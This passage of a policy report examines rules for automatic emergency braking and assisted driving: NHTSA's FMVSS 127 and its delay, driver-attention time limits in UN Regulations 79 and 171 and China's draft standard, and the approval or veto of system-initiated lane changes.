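FMVSS 127 has two tests for false activation, both in daylight at 80 km/h. In one, the car drives over a steel plate of the kind that covers roadworks. In the other, it passes between two parked cars 4.5 metres apart. The AEBS must not add 0.25 g or more to the driver's own braking. This limit is firmer than anything in Regulation 152, but a car that wrongly braked at just under 0.25 g, losing almost 9 km/h every second, would still pass.

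The carmakers argued that the no-contact rule would cause more false braking. A system that has to avoid every collision must brake earlier and on weaker evidence, sometimes for hazards that would have resolved themselves. Volkswagen gave the example of a pedestrian who changes direction to avoid the car. The driver behind, who does not expect the braking, may then hit the car. The Alliance complained that NHTSA had never tried to quantify this risk.

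NHTSA called these claims largely speculative because the petitioners had no data showing that false braking would become more frequent, though the agency had no data showing the opposite. In its cost-benefit analysis, it assumed that the new systems would brake falsely as often as existing ones, so it counted no cost for extra false braking. The agency argued that the rule could still be justified if this assumption was wrong, since the rule's estimated benefits were 17 to 21 times its costs.

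NHTSA estimates the rule's net benefit over the vehicles' lifetimes at between $5.8 billion and $7.3 billion, so additional false braking would have to do billions of dollars' worth of harm to outweigh it. This supports a strict standard but does not establish how strict it should be. A slightly looser one might keep most of the benefit and avoid some of the false braking.

Toyota and Volkswagen asked NHTSA to allow contact at up to 10 km/h. The agency calculated that this would cause an additional 2,192 minor, 31 moderate and three serious pedestrian injuries and one death each year. It valued the loss at $179 million, or 4.9 per cent of the benefits of pedestrian braking. Whether the looser rule would justify that loss depends on how much false braking it would prevent, which neither the agency nor the manufacturers knew.

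They also disagreed about who should deal with false braking. NHTSA prefers to investigate defects and order recalls, because false activations vary too much for a fixed test to capture. The Alliance thought it unfair to punish manufacturers for a side effect of the standard, and compared the problem to injuries from early airbags, which had to inflate very forcefully. NHTSA rejected the comparison because the force was inherent in those airbags, whereas FMVSS 127 does not require cars to brake unnecessarily. That is true, but because a car can fail the standard on a single test run, designers have good reason to make the system more sensitive. Recalls also come only after drivers have experienced the fault.

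The manufacturers succeeded with one technical objection, which concerned the test with the hidden child. The Alliance calculated that a narrow car had about 0.35 seconds to recognise the mannequin and start braking, but only 0.15 seconds in the worst case of permitted measurement errors. Those errors could reduce the gap between the car and the parked vehicles from 1 metre to 0.75 metres. At 5 km/h, the mannequin covers those 25 centimetres in 0.18 seconds, which accounts for nearly all the difference. NHTSA confirmed the problem and changed the layout.

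### Evidence on both kinds of error

The benefits of emergency braking are much better documented than the harm from false activation. NHTSA's final rule cites estimates from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, that vehicles with an AEBS have 50 per cent fewer front-to-rear crashes and that pedestrian systems reduce pedestrian crashes by 25 to 27 per cent. In 2019, light vehicles were involved in nearly 2.2 million rear-end crashes, which killed 1,798 people.

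The IIHS estimates date from 2020 and 2022, so they describe systems that manufacturers fitted before the standard existed. They support emergency braking in general but cannot show what the no-contact rule adds. NHTSA relied on its own track tests and injury models to estimate that effect. It projected that each year the standard would save at least 362 lives, prevent or lessen 24,321 injuries, and cost $354 million.

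The public evidence on false braking consists largely of complaints. NHTSA opened an investigation into certain Freightliner lorries in May 2023 after 18 complaints of braking with no obstacle in the road, according to *NHTSA*, an article in the truckers' magazine Land Line. The investigation was still open in late November 2026. Some of the lorries stopped completely in a traffic lane. FMVSS 127 does not cover lorries this heavy, but the reports show what false braking can do. NHTSA has also investigated complaints about unexpected braking in some 400,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars, and owners of certain Hondas and Mazdas have reported it too, according to Automotive Fleet.

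Drivers may never report false braking that causes no damage, so complaints are a better guide to its causes than to its frequency. Truckers told regulators that guardrails on bends and shadows from overpasses had set off the brakes. The false-activation tests in FMVSS 127 would catch neither problem, because they are run on a straight course with no overhead structures.

There is even less evidence on how drivers respond when a car brakes for no reason. Volkswagen's figures show that drivers rarely switch the system off afterwards, but not whether they accelerate, brake harder or do nothing in the critical second or two.

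### Litigation and delay

The Alliance challenged the standard in a federal appeals court on 17 January 2025 (Alliance for Automotive Innovation, 2025). Three days later, the new administration froze pending regulations, and NHTSA (2025) delayed the amendments it had made in response to the carmakers' petitions. Those amendments, including the new layout for the hidden-child test, were in the published standard by August 2026. In the meantime, manufacturers had to plan new models without knowing which rules would apply. Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026) described them as "in limbo" in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* in April 2026.

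On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for large manufacturers to 1 September 2031, and for small ones to 1 September 2032. In its announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, the agency explained that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". In preliminary tests, model year 2025 cars had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in poor light.

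Two years earlier, NHTSA had argued that the 2029 deadline was realistic because the technology was improving quickly. In a single model year, the share of vehicles that avoided a stationary car in every IIHS run at 70 km/h had risen from 10 to 56 per cent. But the standard's tests go up to 100 km/h and include pedestrians in the dark, and the Alliance had warned at the time that results at lower speeds proved little about performance in those tests. The newer tests support the carmakers on this point.

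Perez (2026) reports in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* that the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the postponement "an unnecessary delay". The group found the decision especially puzzling because the same department is speeding up the introduction of autonomous vehicles, which also rely on automatic braking. If the rule would save 362 lives a year, as NHTSA estimates, a two-year delay would lead to roughly 700 more deaths. The real number is probably lower, since the agency expected many models to comply before the deadline.

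The proposal would also clarify the permitted variation in test speeds and add a procedure for checking that the car detects its own malfunctions. NHTSA refused to write such a procedure into the standard in 2024. The announcement mentions no change to the no-contact rule or the ban on switches. NHTSA is asking the public for data on false activations and the dangers of unexpected braking, which it had faulted carmakers for not supplying. Comments are open for 60 days after the proposal appears in the Federal Register. The compliance deadline remains 1 September 2029 until NHTSA adopts a final version.

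## Hands-off and eyes-off time limits in assisted driving

Drivers must keep supervising a driver control assistance system (DCAS) while it steers and controls speed. UN rules support this by limiting how long a driver's hands can be off the wheel, or eyes off the road, before the car must react. Under the 2024 text of Regulation 171, the car must give a driver who looks away a first warning after at most 5 seconds and begin a controlled stop after at most 18. Regulation 79, an older rule, covers only hands-off time and allows a minute.

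These limits apply to the car and do not permit the driver to look away for 5 seconds. UNECE explains in its introduction to Regulation 171 that the regulation sets no requirements for drivers. The limits are also maximums, so a manufacturer can design the car to warn earlier or go straight to a later stage.

### Regulation 79: a minute without hands

Regulation 79 covers steering equipment, including the lane-keeping functions that carmakers sold before Regulation 171 existed. *Driver Attentiveness to the Driving Task During ADAS Use* (Carsten, Perrier and Jamson, 2023), a review for the UK Department for Transport, describes the regulation's hands-off limits. The car shows a visual warning when the driver has had both hands off the wheel for 15 seconds and adds a sound at 30 seconds. It switches off the steering assistance at 60 seconds, by which time a car travelling at 120 km/h has covered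 2 kilometres.

A driver who holds the wheel while reading a phone gets no warning under this rule. The check on the hands is also weak, because most cars infer a grip from resistance in the steering, a method that takes time and that drivers can fool. Carsten and colleagues recommended touch sensors in the rim instead, which one supplier says can detect a grip in less than half a second.

The last step, switching off the steering assistance, can increase the danger because it leaves nobody steering if the driver is asleep or ill. Carsten and colleagues warned of a period in which neither the driver nor the system has control.

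Still, the UN limits were stricter than some American practice. The same review reports delays of up to 70 seconds with hands-on systems from Tesla and Hyundai in the United States, where both companies varied the delay with the road layout and traffic.

The older limits remained in force after Regulation 171 took effect on 22 September 2024. Regulation 171 excludes steering functions approved under Regulation 79, unless the manufacturer declares them part of a DCAS. Two cars with similar lane-keeping could therefore have very different time limits.

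### Regulation 171: hands and eyes

A DCAS must monitor the driver's hands and gaze. At speeds above 10 km/h, it must issue a hands-on request no later than 5 seconds after the driver lets go of the wheel. It may wait up to 5 seconds longer while it can confirm that the driver has not looked away. The first request can be purely visual, but within 10 seconds the car must add sound or a physical signal such as vibration. If the driver still does not respond, the car must begin a controlled stop within another 10 seconds. The car may therefore take up to 25 seconds to begin stopping after the driver lets go, or 30 if the driver keeps watching the road.

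The eyes-off sequence is shorter. A driver counts as looking away when their gaze is outside every area relevant to the driving task at that moment. If the camera cannot determine the gaze, the system may use head position. Manufacturers define the relevant areas, which can include the mirrors but not the dashboard or instrument panel. A driver who looks at the navigation screen for 6 seconds should therefore get a warning.

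The table shows the longest timeline that UNECE permits for a driver who looks away and does not look back.

| Time since the driver looked away | What the car must have done by then | Distance at 120 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | Issued an eyes-on request | 167 m |
| 8 s | Escalated the request | 267 m |
| 13 s | Issued a direct control alert | 433 m |
| 18 s | Begun a controlled stop | 600 m |

At the direct control alert, the driver must take over the steering, or both steering and speed, without assistance, and looking up is no longer enough. The 10-second countdown to the controlled stop starts at the first escalation, so if every step comes as late as possible, the driver has 5 seconds to respond to this alert before the car begins to stop.

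Braking at a steady 4 m/s², the car would take another 8.3 seconds and 139 metres to stop, about 740 metres from where the driver looked away. If the car can propose or start lane changes, it must also be able to move towards a slower or emergency lane during a controlled stop on a motorway, where this is possible and safe.

A brief look at the road can restart the sequence. The regulation requires the look to last long enough for the situation, and at least 200 milliseconds. A driver who repeatedly looked at a phone for 4.8 seconds and then at the road for 0.2 seconds would have their eyes off the road 96 per cent of the time but never reach the 5-second limit. Manufacturers must have a strategy for repeated short glances, such as requiring a longer look back, but the regulation gives no figures for it.

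The lockout rule leaves a similar gap. A manufacturer must block the system until the vehicle is next started if prolonged inattention leads to more than one controlled stop. Drivers who look up at the twelfth second every time never trigger this mandatory lockout, though a manufacturer may choose to lock them out sooner.

The regulation is much less precise about how much notice the driver gets when they need to intervene. If a DCAS detects that it is approaching one of its limits, it must inform the driver with "appropriate lead time". If it has already exceeded a limit, it must notify the driver immediately and withdraw its assistance in a controllable way. Designers have to allow for the driver's reaction time, but the regulation does not specify it in seconds.

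A driver can be looking away, within the permitted time, when something happens that needs an immediate response. If a stationary lorry comes into view 150 metres ahead just as the driver of a car travelling at 120 km/h looks down, the car would reach it in 4.5 seconds, before the eyes-on request was due. The DCAS must aim to avoid or soften any collision it detects, and the car must have an AEBS. But Regulation 152 requires a car's AEBS to work only up to 60 km/h, so neither rule guarantees that the car will stop in time.

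### How the driver takes back control

A DCAS may stay on while the driver overrides it, as long as the driver's input takes priority.

| Driver's action | What it overrides | When assistance resumes |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes harder than the system | Speed control | After a separate action by the driver |
| Accelerates harder than the system | Speed control | Automatically, up to the current maximum speed |
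| Steers | Steering assistance | No specific rule |

The steering effort needed to override the system must not exceed 50 newtons, roughly the force needed to hold up a 5-kilogram weight. On a steering wheel with a radius of 19 centimetres, that is a torque of 9.5 newton metres. The limit ensures that a driver can overpower the system in an emergency. Manufacturers can set a lower threshold, but if it is too low, an accidental nudge could interrupt the steering assistance. They may also let the driver make small corrections, such as steering around a pothole, without ending the assistance.

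The difference between braking and accelerating makes sense because a driver who brakes harder than the system may have seen a hazard it missed, and a car that sped up again by itself could drive toward that hazard. A driver who accelerates is more likely to want a temporary change.

When the driver turns the system off, the car must not switch to another function that keeps controlling speed or steering, such as adaptive cruise control. That way, the driver does not have to work out which parts of the assistance are still on.

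### The dispute over five seconds

In January 2024, delegates voting on the draft kept the 5-second eyes-off limit, days after the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) objected to it. In *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving*, the council's automation expert, Mütze (2024), welcomed the gaze monitoring and the shorter hands-off limits but wanted the first eyes-off warning after 3.5 seconds, or preferably 2, instead of 5.

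The case for 2 seconds rests on a 2006 study in which Klauer and colleagues found that, in everyday driving, looking away from the road for more than 2 seconds at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash.

The 3.5-second figure comes from the EU's rules for advanced driver distraction warning, a separate system that monitors gaze whether or not the car is steering itself. Above 50 km/h, it must warn the driver after at most 3.5 seconds, or 5 in exceptional situations. Between 20 and 50 km/h, it may wait 6 seconds, in which time a car at just under 50 km/h covers about 80 metres. Mütze considered the longer limit at lower speeds backwards, because drivers often go slower on streets with cyclists and children.

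According to Mütze, the DCAS drafters simplified the EU limit to 5 seconds by adding the exceptional 1.5 seconds to the normal 3.5. He objected that this turned an exception into the rule. If that was the reasoning, it doesn't justify the 5-second limit on safety grounds.

The main practical argument for waiting longer before warning drivers is that frequent warnings annoy them. A contact at Smart Eye, which supplies gaze-tracking systems, told Carsten and colleagues that truck drivers found a 2-second threshold annoying. Annoyance can also affect safety, because drivers may stop using the system or be distracted by its alarms. But the contact cited no study, and Carsten and colleagues concluded that 3 seconds would be preferable. They also reported that carmakers were pressing for longer limits in the EU negotiations, and warned that longer limits would increase the risk of distraction.

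A stronger defence might be that the 2006 result does not automatically apply to assisted driving. A car that keeps its lane and distance should cope with many situations in which a distracted driver would drift or fail to slow down, so a 3-second glance might be less dangerous with a DCAS than without one.

However, assistance also seems to make people look away more. Mütze cites Dunn and colleagues, who found that experienced users were almost twice as likely to drive distracted with the assistance on as when driving manually. Reagan and colleagues studied Volvo's Pilot Assist on real roads and, according to the Leeds review, found that drivers became more likely to take their hands off the wheel or handle a phone the longer they used the system. The effect of a 5-second limit depends on both the risk of each glance and the number of glances, and nobody in this dispute offered a combined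 estimate. Assistance also offers little protection when the system has missed the hazard, which is when supervision matters most. On this evidence, ETSC has the better case for a limit below 5 seconds, but the evidence for exactly 2 seconds is weaker.

The EU has required the separate distraction warning in all new cars and vans since 7 July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Safer cars, safer roads* (2026). This only partly meets ETSC's objection because, as Mütze points out, the minimum requirements cover long looks towards the lap or feet but not towards the dashboard. Carsten and colleagues expected the warning to operate during assisted driving too. If it does, a driver on a motorway could get a warning after looking for 3.5 seconds at a phone in their lap, but only after 5 seconds if the phone is mounted on the dashboard.

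A shorter limit also helps only if drivers respond to the warning. In a test-track study by Yang and colleagues, summarised by Carsten and colleagues, people using Tesla's Autopilot with their hands off the wheel did secondary tasks such as choosing music. The tasks did not change the average time they took to resume control when the car requested it, but they lengthened the slower responses. Long glances away from the road delayed responses, and in three cases the participant did not respond.

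In an American survey that the review also describes, 44 per cent of people using General Motors' Super Cruise and 38 per cent of those using Autopilot had experienced a lockout after ignoring warnings. With Nissan's ProPilot Assist, the driver continues to steer along with the system. Among its users, 38 per cent had never received an attention warning, compared with 10 per cent for Super Cruise and 16 per cent for Autopilot. These groups may differ in age, temperament and driving habits, and the warning systems differ too, so the survey cannot prove that shared steering keeps people attentive. Carsten and colleagues nevertheless considered shared steering promising. It gives the driver something to do, whereas a time limit takes effect only after the driver has stopped paying attention.

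Train drivers must regularly operate a control to show that they are responsive, or the train sounds an alarm and then brakes. The reviewers doubted that this method would suit assisted driving, because frequent requests would annoy drivers and could distract them from the road.

### What gaze tracking cannot show

UNECE acknowledges in the introduction to Regulation 171 that current monitoring detects physical signs of disengagement but cannot directly assess cognitive disengagement, in which the driver's mind is elsewhere. For example, a camera can measure where drivers are looking, but not whether they have understood what is in front of them.

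This is a serious limitation because mental distraction can make a driver look more attentive. Carsten and colleagues describe an experiment in which people drove on a motorway while doing a memory task with sounds. They looked around much less than drivers without the task and concentrated their gaze on the centre of the road, an effect researchers call gaze funnelling. Someone absorbed in a hands-free call may stare straight ahead and miss a car approaching from the side.

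A simple timer would never issue an eyes-on request to this driver. Regulation 171 could give them more time with their hands off the wheel, since the car may delay the hands-on request while their eyes are on the road. In principle, software could look for an unusually narrow gaze pattern, but carmakers maintained in the EU negotiations that current technology could not detect such signs of distraction.

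Regulation 171 requires a further check, such as ruling out drowsiness, when the driver has done nothing for a prolonged period. It sets no time limit for this check and does not define "prolonged".

Sunglasses, strong sunlight, poor calibration or the steering wheel can also prevent the camera from seeing the driver's eyes properly. If a DCAS detects that it temporarily cannot monitor the driver's gaze, it must not take the car out of its lane, but it may continue to assist within the lane.

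These weaknesses matter more as hands-on rules loosen. The 01 series of amendments, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024), lets suitable systems skip hands-on requests, leaving the camera as the main check on the driver. According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, when GRVA adopted a draft 02 series in 2026, Norway's representative welcomed its stronger monitoring provisions but feared that the extra hands-off permissions would bring DCAS too close to automated driving.

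### China's mandatory standard

On 2 July 2026, China announced a mandatory national standard for assisted driving that takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Li, 2026, *National Standard for Combined Driver Assistance Systems Released*). Gasgoo's *China issues safety requirements for combined ADAS systems in intelligent connected vehicles* reports that 70 per cent of new passenger cars in China in 2026 have combined driver assistance, the Chinese term for Level 2 systems.

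The detailed timings below come from the September 2025 consultation draft of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *智能网联汽车 组合驾驶辅助系统安全要求* (2025), and the final standard may differ. Gasgoo reported that a later draft still had graded warnings with time limits in April 2026. All times in the table are the latest permitted, counted from when the driver let go of the wheel or looked away.

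| Step | Regulation 79 | Regulation 171 (2024) | Chinese draft (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hands-off warning | 15 s | 5 s, or 10 s with eyes on the road | Same as Regulation 171 |
| Stronger hands-off warning | 30 s | 15 or 20 s | Same as Regulation 171 |
| Response to hands off | Steering assistance ends at 60 s | Controlled stop begins at 25 or 30 s | Same as Regulation 171 |
| First eyes-off warning | None | 5 s | 5 s |
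| Stronger eyes-off warning | None | 8 s | 8 s |
| Direct control alert | None | 13 s | 13 s |
| Controlled stop for eyes off | None | 18 s | 23 s |

The Chinese draft resembles Regulation 171 because its drafters began by working through that regulation clause by clause. The main difference, shown in the last row, is that the draft counts the final 10 seconds from the direct control alert instead of the first escalation, so a driver has longer to respond to the alert. At 120 km/h, a car covers 767 metres in 23 seconds. The drafters' explanation, the National Automotive Standardization Technical Committee's *《智能网联汽车 组合驾驶辅助系统安全要求》（征求意见稿）编制说明* (2025), is less clear about when the 10 seconds start. Its example for a driver who only looks away counts them from either the escalated eyes-on request or the direct control alert, which would allow a limit of 18 or 23 seconds.

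The same document shows how the hands and eyes limits interact. If a driver has had both hands off the wheel for 6 seconds and then looks away, the car must issue a hands-on request as soon as it recognises this, because the extra 5 seconds apply only while the driver is watching the road.

Only navigation-assisted systems, the most advanced of three categories, must stop the car automatically. Basic systems, which keep to one lane or change lanes when the driver starts the manoeuvre, must give a final warning that lasts at least 10 seconds.

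The draft allows the same 50-newton steering effort for an override but treats braking differently. Assistance with speed may resume without a separate action if the driver's braking has slowed the car by no more than 30 km/h in 2 seconds. That is an average deceleration of up to 4.2 m/s², which is firm braking. The National Automotive Standardization Technical Committee fears that drivers will hesitate to brake if every touch of the pedal switches off the assistance. It describes this rule as consistent with Regulation 171, though the 2024 UN text requires a separate action after any braking override. The Chinese rule may encourage earlier braking, but it also allows the car to speed up again towards a hazard that only the driver has noticed.

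China's draft is stricter with drivers who repeatedly take their hands off the wheel or their eyes off the road. Its track tests check that the system cannot be reactivated after three escalated hands-on or eyes-on requests within 30 minutes, or after two direct control alerts. According to China Daily's *China proposes national safety standards for level-2 driver assistance systems*, the lockout lasts at least 30 minutes. The limit on repeated alerts would lock out some drivers whom the UN minimum misses because they always look up just before the car begins to stop. The car must also confirm that the driver has completed training before the system can activate.

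*China Proposes Tougher L2 Safety Rules and Globalizes L3 Data Recording Standard*, from SESEC, a European standards office in China, says China's draft goes further than the UN rules because it requires hands-on monitoring everywhere, including on motorways. This requirement does differ from the later UN amendments, but the draft's hands-off limits are no shorter than those in the original Regulation 171.

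The track tests for gaze monitoring are also fairly easy. According to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, at least three adults without glasses, hats, masks or beards take turns sitting in the driver's seat on a straight road and closing their eyes. A system could pass these tests and still have trouble detecting when a driver in sunglasses is glancing at a phone beside the windscreen.

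## Manoeuvres the driver must approve or may veto

Besides keeping a vehicle in its lane, some driver control assistance systems (DCAS) can overtake slower traffic, take motorway exits or turn at junctions. Under UN Regulation 171, such a manoeuvre can start in three ways: the driver commands it, the driver confirms a proposal from the system, or the system announces it and goes ahead unless the driver stops it.

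### Who starts the manoeuvre

UNECE defines a manoeuvre as a change of trajectory that takes the vehicle at least partly out of its lane or direction of travel, where it may have to interact with other road users. Several movements in quick succession, such as changing lanes and then turning at a junction, count as one manoeuvre if they serve a single goal, so one approval can cover them all.

| Type | What starts it | What happens if the driver does nothing |
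|---|---|---|
| Driver-initiated | The driver's explicit command, with no prior request from the system | The car stays in its lane |
| Driver-confirmed | The driver's approval of the system's proposal | The car stays in its lane |
| System-initiated | The system, after giving the driver "sufficient notice to react" | The car carries out the manoeuvre |

For all three types, the system may not start a manoeuvre while it is warning the driver about inattention, or if it detects a risk of collision along the planned path.

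Under the 2024 text, the system can prevent a lane change even after the driver approves it. The system must still check that the target lane is free, that the reason for the manoeuvre still exists and that the system can drive stably in the new lane afterwards. It may not propose a lane change without a justifiable reason, or if it knows that other road users would have to brake or swerve unreasonably.

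The types also differ in how far the car must follow traffic law. In its introduction to the regulation, UNECE explains that a system must be designed to obey national traffic rules when it initiates a manoeuvre. When the driver initiates one, the system only assists and does not ensure compliance. UNECE acknowledges that full compliance may not be possible for system-initiated and driver-confirmed manoeuvres because the rules vary so much between countries, and relies on the driver's involvement to compensate. The driver is responsible in every case, including for a lane change that the driver neither requested nor approved.

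### What silence permits

The distinction between approval and veto is much older than assisted driving. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank set out ten levels of automation in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a study of remotely operated underwater vehicles. At level 5, the computer selects an action and carries it out if the human approves. At level 6, it selects an action and informs the human in plenty of time to stop it. Sheridan revised the scale with Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens in 2000, and the new level 6 gave the human only a "restricted time to veto".

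Sheridan and Verplank's levels describe how a person and a computer share a decision, while the SAE levels describe who performs the driving task. A single SAE Level 2 car can therefore offer lane changes at Sheridan and Verplank's level 5 on one road and level 6 on another, and its driver must supervise both.

Approval and veto give the same result if the driver is paying attention and has enough time, because the driver will reject a bad proposal under either arrangement. They also give the same bad result if the driver accepts every proposal out of habit. They differ when the driver does not respond, perhaps because they missed the message or could not decide in time. The car then stays in its lane if the system needs approval, but changes lanes if the system only has to give notice.

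Regulation 152, by contrast, allows emergency braking without the driver's approval, since waiting for it would use up the stopping distance. A lane change to overtake a lorry is rarely that urgent. If the driver fails to respond, the car can slow down and follow the lorry, which delays the driver but seldom creates a danger. The case for changing lanes without approval is stronger when the lane is about to end or an obstacle blocks it than in ordinary overtaking, where the main benefit is convenience.

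A driver who has to confirm dozens of lane changes on a long journey may stop checking each one, and the confirmations are then weak evidence of the driver's judgement. Frequent requests could also draw the driver's attention from the road to the display. A veto system avoids these routine confirmations, but it treats a lack of response as a decision to allow the manoeuvre.

### A lane change at 120 km/h

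Under the 2024 text of Regulation 171, the system should inform the driver at least 3 seconds before a manoeuvre it initiates, "where possible". In 3 seconds, a car at 120 km/h covers 100 metres, and a car approaching in the target lane at 156 km/h gains 30 metres on it.

During those 3 seconds, the driver must notice the message and understand which way the car is about to move. The driver then has to look in the mirror, find the approaching car, judge how quickly it is closing, and check that the traffic ahead has not changed. If the manoeuvre looks unsafe, the driver must remember how to reject it and do so. Suppose reading the message takes one second and checking the mirror takes another. That leaves one second for the decision and the response, and by then the approaching car is 20 metres nearer than when the message appeared.

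Regulation 171 requires the system to be designed so that a lane change does not force an approaching vehicle to brake harder than 3 m/s² or reduce the gap between the vehicles below the distance the DCAS car travels in one second. The calculation assumes that the approaching driver starts braking 0.4 seconds after the DCAS car's front tyre crosses the lane marking, provided the system has already detected the approaching vehicle's full width for at least a second while the DCAS car was moving sideways. Otherwise, it assumes a delay of 1.4 seconds.

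If *v* is the speed of the DCAS car, Δ*v* is the difference in speed and *A* is the assumed delay, the gap at the lane marking must be at least:

Δ*v* × *A* + Δ*v*² / (2 × 3) + *v* × 1 second

For the car approaching at 156 km/h, Δ*v* is 10 m/s. The required gap is 4 + 16.7 + 33.3 = 54 metres with the shorter delay and 64 metres with the longer one. The next table uses the shorter delay and assumes that the notice comes 3 seconds before the tyre reaches the marking.

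| Speed of approaching car | Distance it gains in 3 s | Gap needed at the lane marking | Gap when the notice appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 km/h | 8 m | 36 m | 44 m |
| 156 km/h | 30 m | 54 m | 84 m |
| 200 km/h | 67 m | 125 m | 191 m |

The last row is realistic on a German motorway without a speed limit. In a flat mirror, a car 1.8 metres wide looks about as wide as the full moon at a distance of 191 metres, and in a curved mirror it looks smaller. Its image grows by about half over the next 3 seconds. A driver who glances briefly at the mirror once will see the car but may not see how fast it is approaching.

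The same row shows a weakness in the rule for an apparently empty lane. If the system detects no vehicle behind, it must assume that one is approaching just beyond the range of its sensors, at the speed limit or 130 km/h, whichever is lower. For a DCAS car at 120 km/h, a rear detection range of 36 metres would be enough under this assumption. But a car approaching at 200 km/h needs a gap of 125 metres to avoid braking harder than 3 m/s². The regulation also requires detection with "sufficient range", so an approval authority could require a longer one. If the faster car is still beyond the sensors' range, only the driver can spot it, and must do so within the notice period.

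A driver who misses the deadline can still steer against the manoeuvre. But by then the car may be halfway across the line, and steering back would move it towards the lorry it was about to overtake, while the driver behind is already braking. A late veto can therefore be more dangerous than an early one, and sometimes more dangerous than letting the car finish the manoeuvre.

### Experiments with approval and veto

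Aviation researchers call it management by consent when automation acts only with the operator's approval, and management by exception when it acts unless the operator intervenes. Heath Ruff, S. Narayanan and Mark Draper compared both with manual control in *Human Interaction with Levels of Automation and Decision-Aid Fidelity* (2002). Their participants supervised one, two or four simulated unmanned aircraft. Management by consent had some clear performance advantages over the other two conditions, although the effects on workload, trust and situation awareness also depended on other factors, such as the number of aircraft.

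Approval does not guarantee that people catch mistakes, though. In *Management-by-Consent in Human-Machine Systems* (2001), Wesley Olson and Nadine Sarter had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight simulated descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. In every descent, either the instruction included incompatible goals or the automation was about to carry it out inappropriately. The pilots often failed to detect these conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so allowed the automation to go ahead. They were most likely to miss a conflict when the automation did more than they expected.

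Olson and Sarter's result is the more worrying for assisted driving, because the participants were professionals who had to give active consent. Motorists have less training, and a motorway lane change allows less time than most decisions in a descent. But a lane change is much simpler than a descent, and a driver can check it by looking out of the window or in a mirror. The two experiments favour approval over veto, but they can't establish how many seconds a driver needs, or how much more often a motorist would miss a bad lane change with a veto than with approval.

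### The 01 series drops the three seconds

The 2024 text set a 3-second notice for system-initiated manoeuvres, but the paragraphs meant to contain the main requirements for them were marked only "Reserved". In November 2025 WP.29 voted on a supplement to remove references to these manoeuvres from the original version, to prevent misinterpretation. GlobalAutoRegs records a vote of 41 to none, with 41 of the 61 parties that apply the regulation present.

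Those rules came in the 01 series of amendments. According to the United Nations (2025), no party objected within six months of the notification in March 2025, and the amendments became binding on 26 September 2025. The EU's Spanish edition, carried in Spain's official gazette, BOE, sets no fixed notice time for a system-initiated manoeuvre. The system must aim to inform the driver early enough to understand the manoeuvre and the traffic, taking into account the manoeuvre's complexity and the number of other road users. It may shorten the notice if a collision is imminent, or if the message would conflict with information about a manoeuvre already under way.

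This principle is sensible because 3 seconds may be plenty on an empty road and too little in dense traffic. But a fixed minimum is easier to enforce. Under the new wording, a manufacturer could argue that 2 seconds are enough for a simple lane change, and the approval authority would have to judge whether that is true.

The 01 series adds several protections for the driver's veto:

- The driver must have enough time to reject the manoeuvre before it begins, and an easily accessible way to do so.
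- After a rejection, the system may not start the same manoeuvre again unless circumstances change or a collision is imminent.
- The system may not start a manoeuvre if it has issued an eyes-on request in the previous 7 seconds.
- It must announce a lane change by sound or touch as well as visually, unless it has established that the driver saw the message. A flashing direction indicator does not count as the visual message.
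- It must show whether manoeuvres can currently start by themselves or only after the driver commands or confirms them.

The rule on rejection does not define "circumstances". A driver who refuses to overtake one lorry might get the same announcement at the next, a few hundred metres later, and have to refuse again. A driver who wants to stay in the right-hand lane may find it easier to turn the feature off.

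The most important addition is that, before a system-initiated manoeuvre, the system must have detected that the driver looked in an appropriate direction within an "appropriate period". For a lane change to the left, that would presumably include the left mirror. The manoeuvre can therefore no longer go ahead if the driver is completely inattentive. A driver who watches only the lorry ahead should block the lane change, even unintentionally.

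This narrows the difference between approval and veto, but a glance doesn't show that the driver consents. A driver may look in the mirror out of habit, or look because the announcement was alarming and still be deciding when the car starts to move. The 7-second rule also has a gap, because it applies only after an eyes-on request. At lower speeds, or whenever hands-on requests are in operation, the car can wait until the driver has looked away for 5 seconds before issuing one. A driver who looks at a phone for 4 seconds and then checks the mirror therefore triggers no request, and the system may change lanes even though the driver has had very little time to take in the traffic.

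The 01 series allows system-initiated manoeuvres only on motorways and their slip roads, and only while hands-on requests are active. Because a driver who has let go of the wheel counts as disengaged, the driver's hands should be on the wheel when the manoeuvre starts. The manufacturer must also ask drivers, at least once a month, to confirm that they have read and understood the information about the system. If the car can distinguish between users, the interval can be three months, and drivers need not be asked again once the car has recorded their answer.

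### Approving a lane change with hands off the wheel

The 01 series also permits hands-off driving on motorways at up to 130 km/h. In this mode the system issues no hands-on requests, and the driver may confirm a lane change without holding the wheel, but the car must react sooner when the driver looks away. The time limit for the first eyes-on request is 5 seconds at speeds up to 60 km/h and falls linearly to 3.5 seconds at 130 km/h (about 3.7 seconds at 120 km/h).

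If the system detects that it is approaching a limit at which the driver needs to hold the wheel, it must issue a hands-on request at least 5 seconds beforehand, which is 167 metres at 120 km/h. If it detects the limit later than that, it must tell the driver to take over the steering at once, unless it can keep steering after the driver's hands return to the wheel. The manufacturer must demonstrate to the approval authority that drivers can control these late cases, for which the text sets no minimum number of seconds.

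BMW sold a hands-off system in Germany before Regulation 171 existed. Its 5 Series, launched in 2023, let drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways at up to 130 km/h as long as they watched the road. The older UN steering rules required hands-on warnings, so BMW needed an exemption. Article 39 of the EU's type-approval regulation allows exemptions for new technologies that do not fit existing rules, if the manufacturer shows that they are at least as safe. A national authority can grant a provisional approval, which is valid only in its own country unless other countries accept it.

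The BMW system proposes a lane change, and the driver can confirm it by looking in the door mirror. This makes approval quick and encourages the driver to look where the car is going. It also combines checking whether a lane change is safe with deciding to make it, which are separate acts in ordinary driving. A driver who looks in the mirror, sees a fast car and wants to refuse has already confirmed the lane change and has to cancel it.

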